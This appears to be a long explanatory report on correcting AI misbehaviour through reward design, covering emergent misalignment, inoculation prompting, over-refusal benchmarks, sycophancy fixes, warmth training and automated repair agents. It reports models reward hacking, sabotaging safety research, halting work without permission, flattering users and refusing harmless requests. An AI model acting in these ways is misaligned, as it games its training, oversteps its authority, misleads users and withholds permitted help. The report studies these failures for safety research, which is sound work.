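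Broader training does not replace a sound reward. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. The training also has not removed every form of agentic misalignment. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer Claude models halted or altered work without permission in a simulated research project, although they told the team what they had done.

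### Rewarding beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried a broad correction that changes the reward. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote difficult conversations to test these traits in 12 fields, from medicine to creative writing, along with criteria for a good answer. The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture with these conversations. They gave a comparison model the same amount of training on the ordinary mixture alone.

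The model trained with the new data did better on 44 of 53 tests built by others or already used by OpenAI. The tests covered subjects including deception, reward hacking and health advice. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correcting for the number of tests, Jagadeesh and colleagues found 30 statistically significant improvements and 3 significant declines.

The benefit could also spread to subjects missing from the new data. A model whose new data covered only health improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. In coding tasks with no honest solution, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a general misalignment test rose by only 3.7 points, which could be chance. Another model gave better health advice even though its new data included no health or science conversations.

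The most useful experiment for reward design kept the conversations the same and changed only the reward. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests when it was rewarded for beneficial traits, but on none when it was rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. As with Anthropic's advice data, training on good questions helped little until it also reinforced good answers.

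Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that refusals don't explain the results, because the new model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only questions that both models answered. The average gain on those questions was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

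But seven of those 20 tests measured traits the model had trained on. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and scores for scheming and for deception in the model's written reasoning barely changed. More frequent refusals may account for much of the improvement in those areas. Refusing could still be good behaviour, since many of the tests prompt the model to do something harmful.

A model might also behave better only because it recognises a test. To address this, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked separately at 16 tests based on real use of OpenAI's products. The new model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 overall. Recognising artificial tests could explain part of the difference, although the real-use tests may have left less room for improvement.

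Rewarding good health advice can reduce cheating in code. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest this is because many kinds of behaviour depend on a few general traits, such as honesty. If so, a model that does well on one alignment test should tend to do well on others. Across 13 OpenAI models, they found an average correlation of only 0.107 between tests. One underlying factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. The tests seem to have something in common, but most of the variation between models is specific to particular tests or groups of tests.

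### Narrow training can have broad effects

The same mechanism could also spread bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on a narrow kind of misbehaviour produces worse misbehaviour across many subjects. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original experiment found no such effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

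A common explanation is that a language model can imitate many characters and that training makes some of them more likely. A malicious assistant would write insecure code that nobody asked for, so learning to write such code may strengthen that character in general. Reward hacking can apparently have the same effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that knew about reward hacks learned to use them during reinforcement learning. At about the same point in training, the models also began trying to sabotage safety research.

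OpenAI's broad training on beneficial traits gave some protection against bad behavior spreading from one area to others. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model without this training on bad medical advice, its score on a misalignment test outside health fell by 0.36. The same fine-tuning lowered the score of a model with the training by only 0.08. But the first model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given similar protection.

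Emergent misalignment is also uneven and depends on details of the data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that its severity varied between questions. They tried different learning schedules, hoping a model could learn the narrow task without the wider misbehaviour, but found no strong examples. The goblin habit also spread beyond its original personality, although it was not malicious.

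Some apparent repairs of emergent misalignment have been misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They tested only one moderately sized model, but their result shows how a superficial difference in the data can make a repair look durable when it isn't.

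In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic argues that even narrow training can change a model's broader understanding of what it is. Its example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when somebody raises an emotional topic. If Claude has to follow the rule even when doing so doesn't help the person, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user, and act that way in other situations. Anthropic therefore generally prefers teaching values and judgement to imposing rules. It accepts, however, that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions.

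This is a reason to be careful with small repairs, since a rule that looks harmless in its own setting could affect behavior far outside it. That is still a conjecture, because the emergent-misalignment experiments used insecure code and plainly bad advice, and the effects of training on overcautious but well-meant answers might not spread in the same way.

### Limiting the spread by changing the prompt

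The insecure-code experiment also suggests a repair. The code written for teaching was just as insecure, but because the user had asked for it, it gave less reason to think that the assistant was malicious. In inoculation prompting, developers use this effect by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaving the request out when people use the model.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method with supervised fine-tuning. The method replaces each pair of prompt and answer $(x, y)$ with $(x', y)$, where $x'$ also asks for the fault in $y$. In one experiment, every answer was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected result but failed on other inputs. The added instruction asked for such a program. Models trained this way later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than models trained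 on the same answers with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions tested, they did better than before training, probably because the cheating programs still taught them correct syntax and how to follow a request.

The wording of an inoculation instruction affects how well it works. Instructions that produced the fault more strongly before training tended to work better as inoculation, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, the original model did not follow the instructions, so choosing them by this measure failed. In an experiment on sycophancy, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

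In a November 2025 paper, Anthropic applied inoculation prompting to reinforcement learning in its production environments by telling the model that reward hacking was allowed. This substantially reduced the wider misalignment, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). A sentence or two in a prompt can therefore affect behaviour broadly. But the instruction leaves the loophole open, so designers still need to repair the environment or its grader.

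Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on well-behaved answers paired with an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced misalignment more than training on the same kind of answers without the instruction. The method teaches the model to behave well despite a bad instruction, unlike inoculation, which pairs bad instructions with bad answers so that the model connects the bad behaviour with the request.

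Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction used for inoculation can become a trigger for the unwanted behavior. After training on details of Hitler's life, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in the format of the training examples. Inoculation mostly stopped this, but putting the inoculation instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some models also claimed to be Hitler after an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, which has similar wording to the inoculation instruction but the opposite meaning.

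The problem was smaller when a model trained on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. In an experiment with obviously false answers to trivia questions, the exact inoculation prompt made GPT-4.1 give misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Similar or opposite prompts had no such effect. These results are mildly encouraging for Anthropic's use of inoculation prompting, although not every model that Dubiński and colleagues tried benefited from training on its own answers.

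Broader training can leave the same kind of trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. With a system prompt to answer in a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure-code data, the rate was 22.3%. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked better, but the Python prompt still produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions. Tests whose prompts don't resemble the original bad data could miss this.

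### What this means for reward design

Anthropic and OpenAI produced the strongest evidence for broad corrections using their own models and many internal tests that outsiders can't repeat. Both published some unfavourable results, such as the failure of unrewritten advice and the rise in refusals, which makes their accounts more credible but doesn't replace independent replication. Dubiński, Rao and their colleagues provide some outside evidence about how bad behaviour spreads, but less about whether good behaviour does. When OpenAI's results appeared, nobody had directly compared its method with Anthropic's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*.

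It is also hard to tell which part of a broad correction caused the improvement. Between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic changed its documents, example conversations, environments and rewards. Its smaller experiments show that several of these changes can help, but not how much each contributed to the improvement in the released model. If a side effect appears, developers can't simply switch off the part that caused it, as they could with a separate correction term.

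Most of Anthropic's comparisons used supervised fine-tuning rather than a reward. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards, and OpenAI's experiment used reinforcement learning throughout. Both sets of experiments still depend on some way of recognising good answers. OpenAI's criteria for truthfulness or fairness are proxies, which a model might learn to hack with longer or stronger training.

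Designers also shouldn't expect the same generalisation in systems that aren't language models. A language model has learned from many descriptions of honest and careful people before this training begins, and a few million tokens may be enough to make it draw on them. A traffic controller trained only on vehicle speeds has no concept of a considerate driver, so if its reward leaves out cars waiting on the ramps, the designers still have to add those cars to the reward.

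## How corrections overshoot, and how to limit their strength

Designers who add waiting time to a traffic system's reward also have to decide how much each minute should count. If it counts for too little, the system keeps blocking the ramps, but if it counts for too much, the system lets cars onto a motorway that is already jammed. Some of the clearest examples of this kind of overcorrection come from chatbots. After Meta trained its Llama 2 model to refuse dangerous requests, the model refused to say where to buy a can of Coke.

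### Refusing harmless requests

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) created an early benchmark for this error, *XSTest*. They wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, in ten groups of 25. Some contain a word with two meanings, while others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime or the private details of a fictional character. They also wrote 200 harmful questions by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, so that a question about killing a Python process (a running program) became one about killing a person. A model that responds only to the word "kill" will treat both questions the same way.

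The researchers labelled all the answers by hand. Llama 2, with Meta's original safety instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. A typical partial refusal objected to the idea of killing time at an airport, then suggested ways to pass the time there. The model fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with a safe context, such as how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*, even though it mostly recognised the context. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 questions, 13 of them about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

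Röttger and colleagues call the likely cause lexical overfitting, where a model reacts more to particular words than to the meaning of the sentence. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety training. They couldn't check this because Meta had not published the training data.

The models in that study are now old, and its questions are all single English sentences, but newer models have had the same problem. In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged complaints that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, and said that its successor, GPT-5.3 Instant, did this much less. Broad training can also make a model refuse more often, as OpenAI found with its training on beneficial traits.

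### What makes a model refuse too often

A small calculation shows how several causes of wrongful refusal fit together. Suppose that in training, answering a harmless request earns 1 point, answering a harmful one costs $w$ points, and refusing earns nothing. If the model puts the probability that a request is harmful at $p$, answering earns $(1-p) - wp$ on average. Refusing is better when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+w}.$$

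With a penalty of 1, the model refuses a request when its estimated probability of harm is above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% with a penalty of 9, and to 1% with a penalty of 99.

Suppose the model notices only whether a request contains the word "kill". If 90 of every 100 training requests with that word are harmful, the model estimates $p$ at 0.9 and refuses them all, even if only 5 in 100 are harmful in real use. The designers could add harmless examples until the training data match real use, which would bring $p$ down to 0.05. The model would then answer all requests with the word if the penalty were 1, including the 5 in 100 that are harmful, and refuse them all if the penalty were 30, including the 95 that are harmless. Changing the penalty can't produce the right behaviour, because the model can't tell the two kinds of request apart.

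A model that reads the whole sentence might put $p$ at 0.001 for killing a Python process and 0.98 for killing a person. Any penalty between about 0.02 and 999 then produces the right response to both. The numbers are invented, but such a wide range suggests that designers gain more from teaching a model to distinguish the cases than from adjusting the penalty.

One way to teach the distinction is to train on pairs of examples that differ only in what makes one of them harmful. Röttger and colleagues suggest this might reduce wrongful refusals. Counterexamples helped somewhat in the rescue game described earlier, making the reward model respond less to the yellow bar alone.

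Google had a problem of this kind with the image generator in its Gemini app, which it launched in February 2024 and partly withdrew three weeks later. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular historical setting.

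The second fault was that the model became much more cautious over time than Google had intended, and refused some innocuous requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, described the two faults as overcompensating and being over-conservative. They need different repairs, because reducing how much the model varies the people in its pictures would not stop the refusals, and reducing the refusals could produce more inaccurate pictures. Google stopped all image generation of people while it worked on both. Raghavan gave no figures and did not say how the tuning worked, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from missing examples and how much from tuning the model too strongly.

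Designers can easily make a correction too strong when they set its strength by trial and error. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, warn that tuning a reward by hand to improve behaviour in one situation can produce unexpected behaviour in others. Li and colleagues' length factor, for example, held back the model's progress in mathematics when they set it too high.

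### Adding one fix to another

Meta released Llama 2 with two safeguards, safety training and a system prompt that told it to be safe. Röttger and colleagues tested the model with and without the prompt. They did the same with a model from Mistral, which had released it without moderation and later offered a safety prompt for it.

| Model | Harmless questions fully refused | Harmful questions fully refused |
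|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without the safety prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 with the safety prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Mistral without the safety prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral with the safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |

With the prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 4 more harmful questions and 60 more harmless ones. Even the gain on those 4 was small, because the model had already partly refused them without the prompt. Mistral's model, with its prompt, fully refused 128 more harmful questions and 22 more harmless ones. The prompts were worded differently and the models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it makes sense that a safeguard helps more when nothing else is already doing the same job.

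This could happen with the rewards in the calculation above if one team added a penalty of 9 for harmful answers and another team, unaware of the first, added the same penalty, for a total of 18. The model would then refuse any request it rates as more than about 5% likely to be harmful, although each team meant to set the threshold at 10%.

Meta withdrew the prompt after an early version of the *XSTest* paper and other criticism. Without it, the model fully refused less than half as many harmless questions, but it still fully refused 14% of them, presumably because of its safety training. The prompts were also inconsistent. With its safety prompt, Mistral's model refused to justify discrimination against Romani people but readily justified it against disabled people. A prompt can therefore be too strong for some requests and too weak for others. Making such a prompt stricter or more lenient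 overall will reduce one error but increase the other.

Some of the damage comes from giving the model only two options, helping or refusing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), this works badly for subjects such as biology and computer security, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within its safety policy, and judged the answer itself instead of guessing what the user intended. OpenAI reports that this made the model safer and more helpful than training it to refuse. A model that is unsure about a request can then give a general explanation, which is more useful to an innocent user than a refusal.

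### Correcting ChatGPT's flattery

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. It collected conversations resembling those in ChatGPT, scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common in the main model's answers to free users and 75% less common for paying users.

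The results from real conversations make it less likely that the model merely learned to pass the test. But OpenAI calls them preliminary and doesn't say whether a different grader produced them. If the grader that rewarded the model in training also measured its improvement, the model might have learned to avoid the sycophancy that grader detects while flattering people in other ways.

A sycophancy score also can't show whether the correction went too far. A model that disagreed with everyone, including people who are right, would score very well. To detect overcorrection, developers would need harmless look-alikes similar to those in *XSTest*, such as prompts in which a user states a correct belief and asks the model to confirm it. The system card's section on sycophancy reports no such test, so it shows that GPT-5 flattered users less, but not whether it had become more contrarian.

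Many users objected to the new model's tone. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reported a flood of complaints that GPT-5's answers were shorter and less engaging. Users also complained about slower responses and tighter message limits, and some suspected that OpenAI was cutting costs. So the reaction doesn't measure the effect of the sycophancy training alone. Another reason for the reaction, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, was that people can form powerful bonds with a model and need time to move to another one.

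OpenAI changed GPT-5's tone on 15 August 2025, eight days after it published the system card. Its announcement, quoted in Dataconomy (2025), said that GPT-5 had felt too formal and would now add small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said its internal tests found no rise in sycophancy, but it did not describe the tests. Such praise is harmless when the question is good, but a model that praises every question is flattering people again.

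The complaints about tone then changed direction more than once. In November 2025, users found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar, a complaint that led OpenAI to discover the goblin problem. GPT-5.2 Instant, by contrast, could seem overbearing. It made unwarranted assumptions about how users felt and used phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath.", as 9to5Mac reported when OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would do less of this. OpenAI has not said that any of these faults came from correcting an earlier one, and each model differed from the last in many ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the safety measures as largely the same as for GPT-5.2 Instant, so the company apparently expected to reduce refusals and lecturing without replacing its safeguards.

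### What happens when developers train for warmth

Users who find a chatbot cold will probably ask for a warmer one, and training it to be warmer can bring back some of the original fault. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, from a small open one to GPT-4o. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping the exact meaning. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version on questions with verifiable answers.

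| Subject of the questions | Average rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 percentage points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 percentage points |
| Trivia | 4.9 percentage points |

After adjusting for differences between models and subjects, the researchers estimated that the warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average than the originals'. This was a substantial increase, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. When users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals'.

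Other published figures are larger and easy to misread. In a summary for their university, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is well above the averages in its results and presumably describes particular models and conditions. If a model was 80% accurate, the average effect would lower its accuracy to about 73%, a relative fall of roughly 9%.

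The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, to check whether any further training would have the same effect. The changes in error rate ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. Shorter answers didn't explain the result either, since the estimated effect of warmth was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Asking for warmth in a system prompt instead of training for it increased errors in some cases, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

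The study's definition of warmth included "validating language", so some of the agreement with false beliefs may come directly from the style of the training examples. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so some changes in content may have gone unnoticed. Developers of commercial chatbots can also use more elaborate training, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that rewarding warmth and accuracy together might preserve both. The study therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's change of tone made GPT-5 less accurate, but it does show why a developer should check. Standard tests could miss the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest one, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge, and all of them refused harmful requests about as often as before.

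### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

If designers don't know how strong a penalty should be, they can say how much of the unwanted behaviour they will tolerate and let the training process find the penalty. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under the existing reward, $J_c(\pi)$ the average amount of unwanted behaviour, and $d$ the tolerated level. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{such that} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

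The usual way to solve it is to train on the reward $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ measures the unwanted behaviour at each step and λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the size of the penalty. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr).$$

The step size η controls how fast the penalty changes. When the unwanted behaviour exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the penalty rises. When it is under the limit, the penalty falls, but never below zero.

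Suppose the traffic system can hold cars on the ramp, and an average wait of $x$ minutes improves its score by $8x - x^2$. Without a penalty, it makes cars wait 4 minutes on average, but the designers will accept at most 2. With a penalty of λ per minute, the system scores highest with a wait of $(8-\lambda)/2$ minutes, or no wait if λ is above 8. The table shows what happens with a step size of 1 if the designers start with no penalty and if they start with a penalty of 10, which is far too high.

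| Round | Penalty, starting from 0 | Average wait | Penalty, starting from 10 | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 minutes | 10 | None |
| 2 | 2 | 3 minutes | 8 | None |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 minutes | 6 | 1 minute |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.25 minutes | 5 | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 3.75 | 2.13 minutes | 4.5 | 1.75 minutes |

Both penalties approach 4, the value at which cars wait exactly 2 minutes. The designers didn't need to guess that number, and the system recovered from a bad initial guess without anyone noticing the overcorrection. The step size still matters, because with a step size of 4 and no initial penalty, the penalty would alternate between 0 and 8 forever, and the wait between 4 minutes and none.

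If the designers had set the limit at 5 minutes, the penalty would have stayed at zero, because the system would not have made cars wait that long even without a penalty. In general, while the unwanted behaviour is below the limit, the update keeps lowering any positive penalty, so training can settle only when the behaviour is exactly at the limit or the penalty is zero. In symbols, $\lambda\,(J_c(\pi^*) - d) = 0$ for the final policy $\pi^*$.

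De Cooman and Suykens prove a version of this for several limits at once, each with its own learned weight. Only the limits that the best policy meets with no room to spare change the final reward. De Cooman and Suykens describe these changes as typically the "smallest possible", which connects this method with the minimal repairs discussed earlier. But here the designers only need to describe what they want to limit, not the policy they want. A limit that doesn't change the final reward may still have helped during training by steering the system away from bad behaviour until it found something better.

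This would help when several corrections target the same behaviour. If one correction already keeps harmful answers below the tolerated level, the penalty for a second limit on them falls to zero. Llama 2's safety prompt, by contrast, stayed in force however safe the model already was. Designers can also set separate limits on harmful answers and wrongful refusals, so that a model can't meet the first limit by refusing everything.

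Sometimes no policy can meet all the limits. De Cooman and Suykens show that the penalty weights on the impossible limits then grow towards infinity, so designers could treat steadily rising weights as a warning. For example, a model that notices only the word "kill" can't both refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. The penalties for both failures would keep rising, which would show designers early on that no balance between them works.

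The limit in the example applies to an average, which can hide serious failures. The average wait can be 2 minutes even if one car in thirty waits an hour and the others don't wait at all. De Cooman and Suykens also derive limits for particular situations, such as how often a system may be in a given state or how likely it may be to take a given action there. Each limit has its own learned change to the reward, so the correction can be strong in one place and absent elsewhere. They tested their methods in two simple environments, and the relevant situations for a language model would be much harder to list.

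### When the limit uses a bad measure

A limit still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose $d$. But a tolerated wait of 2 minutes is easier to discuss than a penalty of 4 points per minute, since people who know nothing about the reward can say whether the wait is reasonable.

The more serious objection is that a limit on a bad measure is still a proxy. A limit on the time cars spend stationary, like the earlier penalty, would still let them crawl along the ramp. The multiplier makes this worse in one respect, because it raises the penalty until the measured waiting is low enough, whether or not people get onto the motorway any sooner.

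Wrongful refusals are also hard to measure. Röttger and colleagues tested a method that counts an answer as a refusal if it begins with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". On harmless questions, this method classed 13.2% of GPT-4's answers as refusals, but researchers who read the answers found full or partial refusals in only 8.4%. One answer miscounted as a refusal began with sympathy for the death of the user's hamster. For the original Llama 2, the method gave 48.4%, below the 59.6% found by reading. A limit based on this method would discourage condolences, and a model could meet it by refusing in different words.

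A limit does have one advantage over a fixed penalty when the measure is flawed. Once the system meets the limit with room to spare, the penalty shrinks, so the system gains less from exploiting the measure further. Under a fixed penalty, it gains from every further reduction, however low the score already is. OpenAI's table of sycophancy results, for instance, marks lower scores as better but doesn't specify what score would be low enough. If OpenAI chose a tolerated level, it could stop trying to lower the score when GPT-5 reached it, though a model might still get there by dropping its compliments and continuing to agree with false claims.

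## Testing whether a repair is too narrow or too strong

No single score can show whether a repair for sycophancy, or any other failure, is too narrow or too strong. Developers have to measure how often the old failure still occurs and how much good behaviour the repair has damaged, including in situations the repair's designers did not have in mind.

### The test procedure

The two most important measures are the safety failure rate and the false positive rate. The first is how often the failure occurs in test cases meant to provoke it. The second is how often the model wrongly refuses, hedges or objects in harmless cases that look similar, such as the questions in *XSTest*. Developers should also measure both rates on the original model, using the same cases, or they may blame the repair for refusals that the original model also made.

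The tests below run roughly from cheap to expensive, so that most bad repairs fail early.

| Test | Sign of a narrow repair | Sign of an overcorrection |
|---|---|---|
| New cases of the failure | The failure still occurs, although the model handles its training examples well | None, since a model that refuses everything passes |
| Harmless look-alikes | None | The model refuses, hedges or objects more than before |
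| Failure types absent from training | The failure rate is low for familiar types and high for these | The model also rejects harmless versions of these types |
| General capability | None | Scores fall in knowledge, mathematics or following instructions |
| Open-ended audits | The auditor brings out the failure, or a close relative, by another route | The model becomes evasive or preachy in ordinary conversation |
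| Longer optimisation | The proxy score keeps rising while an independent measure falls | Refusals keep increasing with further training |
| Limited release | Users meet the old failure in new forms | Users complain, rephrase harmless requests or give up |

In an open-ended audit, another model plays the user, invents its own situations and tries to bring out bad behaviour over several turns. Such audits showed that training Claude on scenarios like the blackmail test had not improved its behaviour in general.

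Developers should keep at least one of these tests hidden from whoever designs the repair. If the designers adjust the repair after seeing a bad result on this held-out test, they are fitting the repair to the test, and they will need a new held-out test to find out whether the repair generalises.

How developers should test a repair under longer optimisation depends on whether they repaired the reward or the model. If they repaired the reward, they should train past the point where they plan to stop. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discovered this way that their repaired insulin reward still had a fault. Developers who fine-tuned the model directly should continue with whatever training comes next, then repeat the earlier tests to see whether the repair still works.

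### How A3 tests and adjusts its own repairs

In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an AI agent that runs several of these tests itself and changes the repair in response. They built it in a research programme run by Anthropic and released the code. A3, short for Automated Alignment Agent, starts from one example of a model misbehaving and works as follows:

1. The model describes how the request led to the failure. This gives a first hypothesis about what triggers it.
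2. The agent proposes further hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an existing one. A hypothesis is a category of requests that should trigger the failure, such as conversations in which the user rejects a correct answer.
3. For each hypothesis, the agent generates 20 harmful requests, then makes 20 benign ones by replacing the harmful part.
4. It measures how often the model fails on the harmful requests and overreacts to the benign ones, and uses the results to choose the next hypotheses.
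5. It sets aside 70% of the material for training, 20% for validation and 10% for a final test. The training and validation requests come from the same hypotheses, while the final test uses hypotheses that differ clearly from them.
6. It fine-tunes the model, looks at the results, and changes the training settings and the mix of data before trying again.

Zhang and colleagues tried A3 on sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks in one request. The benign requests differ by fault. For sycophancy, the user corrects a wrong answer, and the model should accept the correction. For political bias, the user asks a plain factual question, and the model should answer without hedging.

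The agent had to keep the safety failure rate below 5% and the loss on capability benchmarks to at most 1%, then make the false positive rate as low as possible within those limits. This is a simple way to handle the trade-off between errors, but it applies the same 5% limit to every fault. A 5% failure rate may be acceptable for flattery but far too high for instructions on making a weapon.

On unfamiliar sycophancy cases, A3's repair of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, had a safety failure rate of 5.3% and a false positive rate of 1.1%. The safety failure rate is slightly above the target, but the test was too small to show that the true rate exceeds it. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses produce 50 to 60, and a tenth of those would supply only 100 to 120 harmful requests. At that size, 5.3% is about six failures, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

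Simpler repairs did worse. Putting 20 good examples in the prompt, with no training, left a failure rate of 35% on the same cases. For jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues also tried a fixed recipe: generate many requests, keep the 10% that caused the most trouble, and train on corrected answers to those. The resulting model failed on 19% of familiar cases and 12.7% of unfamiliar ones. It is odd that the model did better on unfamiliar cases. Those cases may have been mild, so a low failure rate on new cases isn't always evidence of generalisation.

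A3's repair looked less effective on a sycophancy benchmark written by other researchers, where the model's score fell from 68% to 42% (lower is better). That is an improvement, but the score is still far above the 5.3% on A3's own final test. The two tests measure somewhat different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, A3 generates both its training data and its final test, and these may resemble each other more than either resembles what users write.

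The sycophancy repair seemed to have little effect on the model's capability. The model scored 52.9% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, before the repair and 52.4% after. However, each score has a margin of error of 2.5 points, which is too large to confirm that the loss was below 1%. Developers would need about 19,000 questions per model to measure the difference between two models' scores to within a point, or fewer if they compared the answers question by question.

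The clearest overcorrection occurred when Zhang and colleagues took a simple training recipe they had tuned by hand for Qwen and used the same settings on Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size. Llama's MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%, little better than guessing, since most questions have ten options. A3 avoided this drop by filling 85% of Llama's training mix with general material, but the failure rate then fell by only a little more than 2 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety examples to a model's general training from the start instead of repairing it afterwards. Developers who can't do that should at least repeat the capability tests for every model they repair, even if the recipe worked on the last one.

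### Ten failures and how to score them

A3 varies the data and settings of one kind of repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents invent the whole training method. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten failures for up to 48 hours. Each agent wrote a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents had the names of the benchmarks that made up the score but no access to the questions, and a monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

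The score has to combine three to five benchmarks with different starting points. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues calculate the closed fraction,

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b},$$

where the baseline is the model's score before the repair and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 0.75 of the gap. A negative fraction means that the repair made things worse.

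They then take the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ fractions together and takes the $n$th root. If a repair closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its geometric mean is 0, whereas its ordinary average is 0.6. If it closes 0.1 of the gap on the third, its geometric mean is 0.43. A narrow repair therefore can't make up for a benchmark it neglects by doing better on the others.

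The table shows the best result for each failure and what was new in a held-out benchmark that the agents did not optimise for or know about.

| Failure | Model repaired | Gap closed | What was new in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
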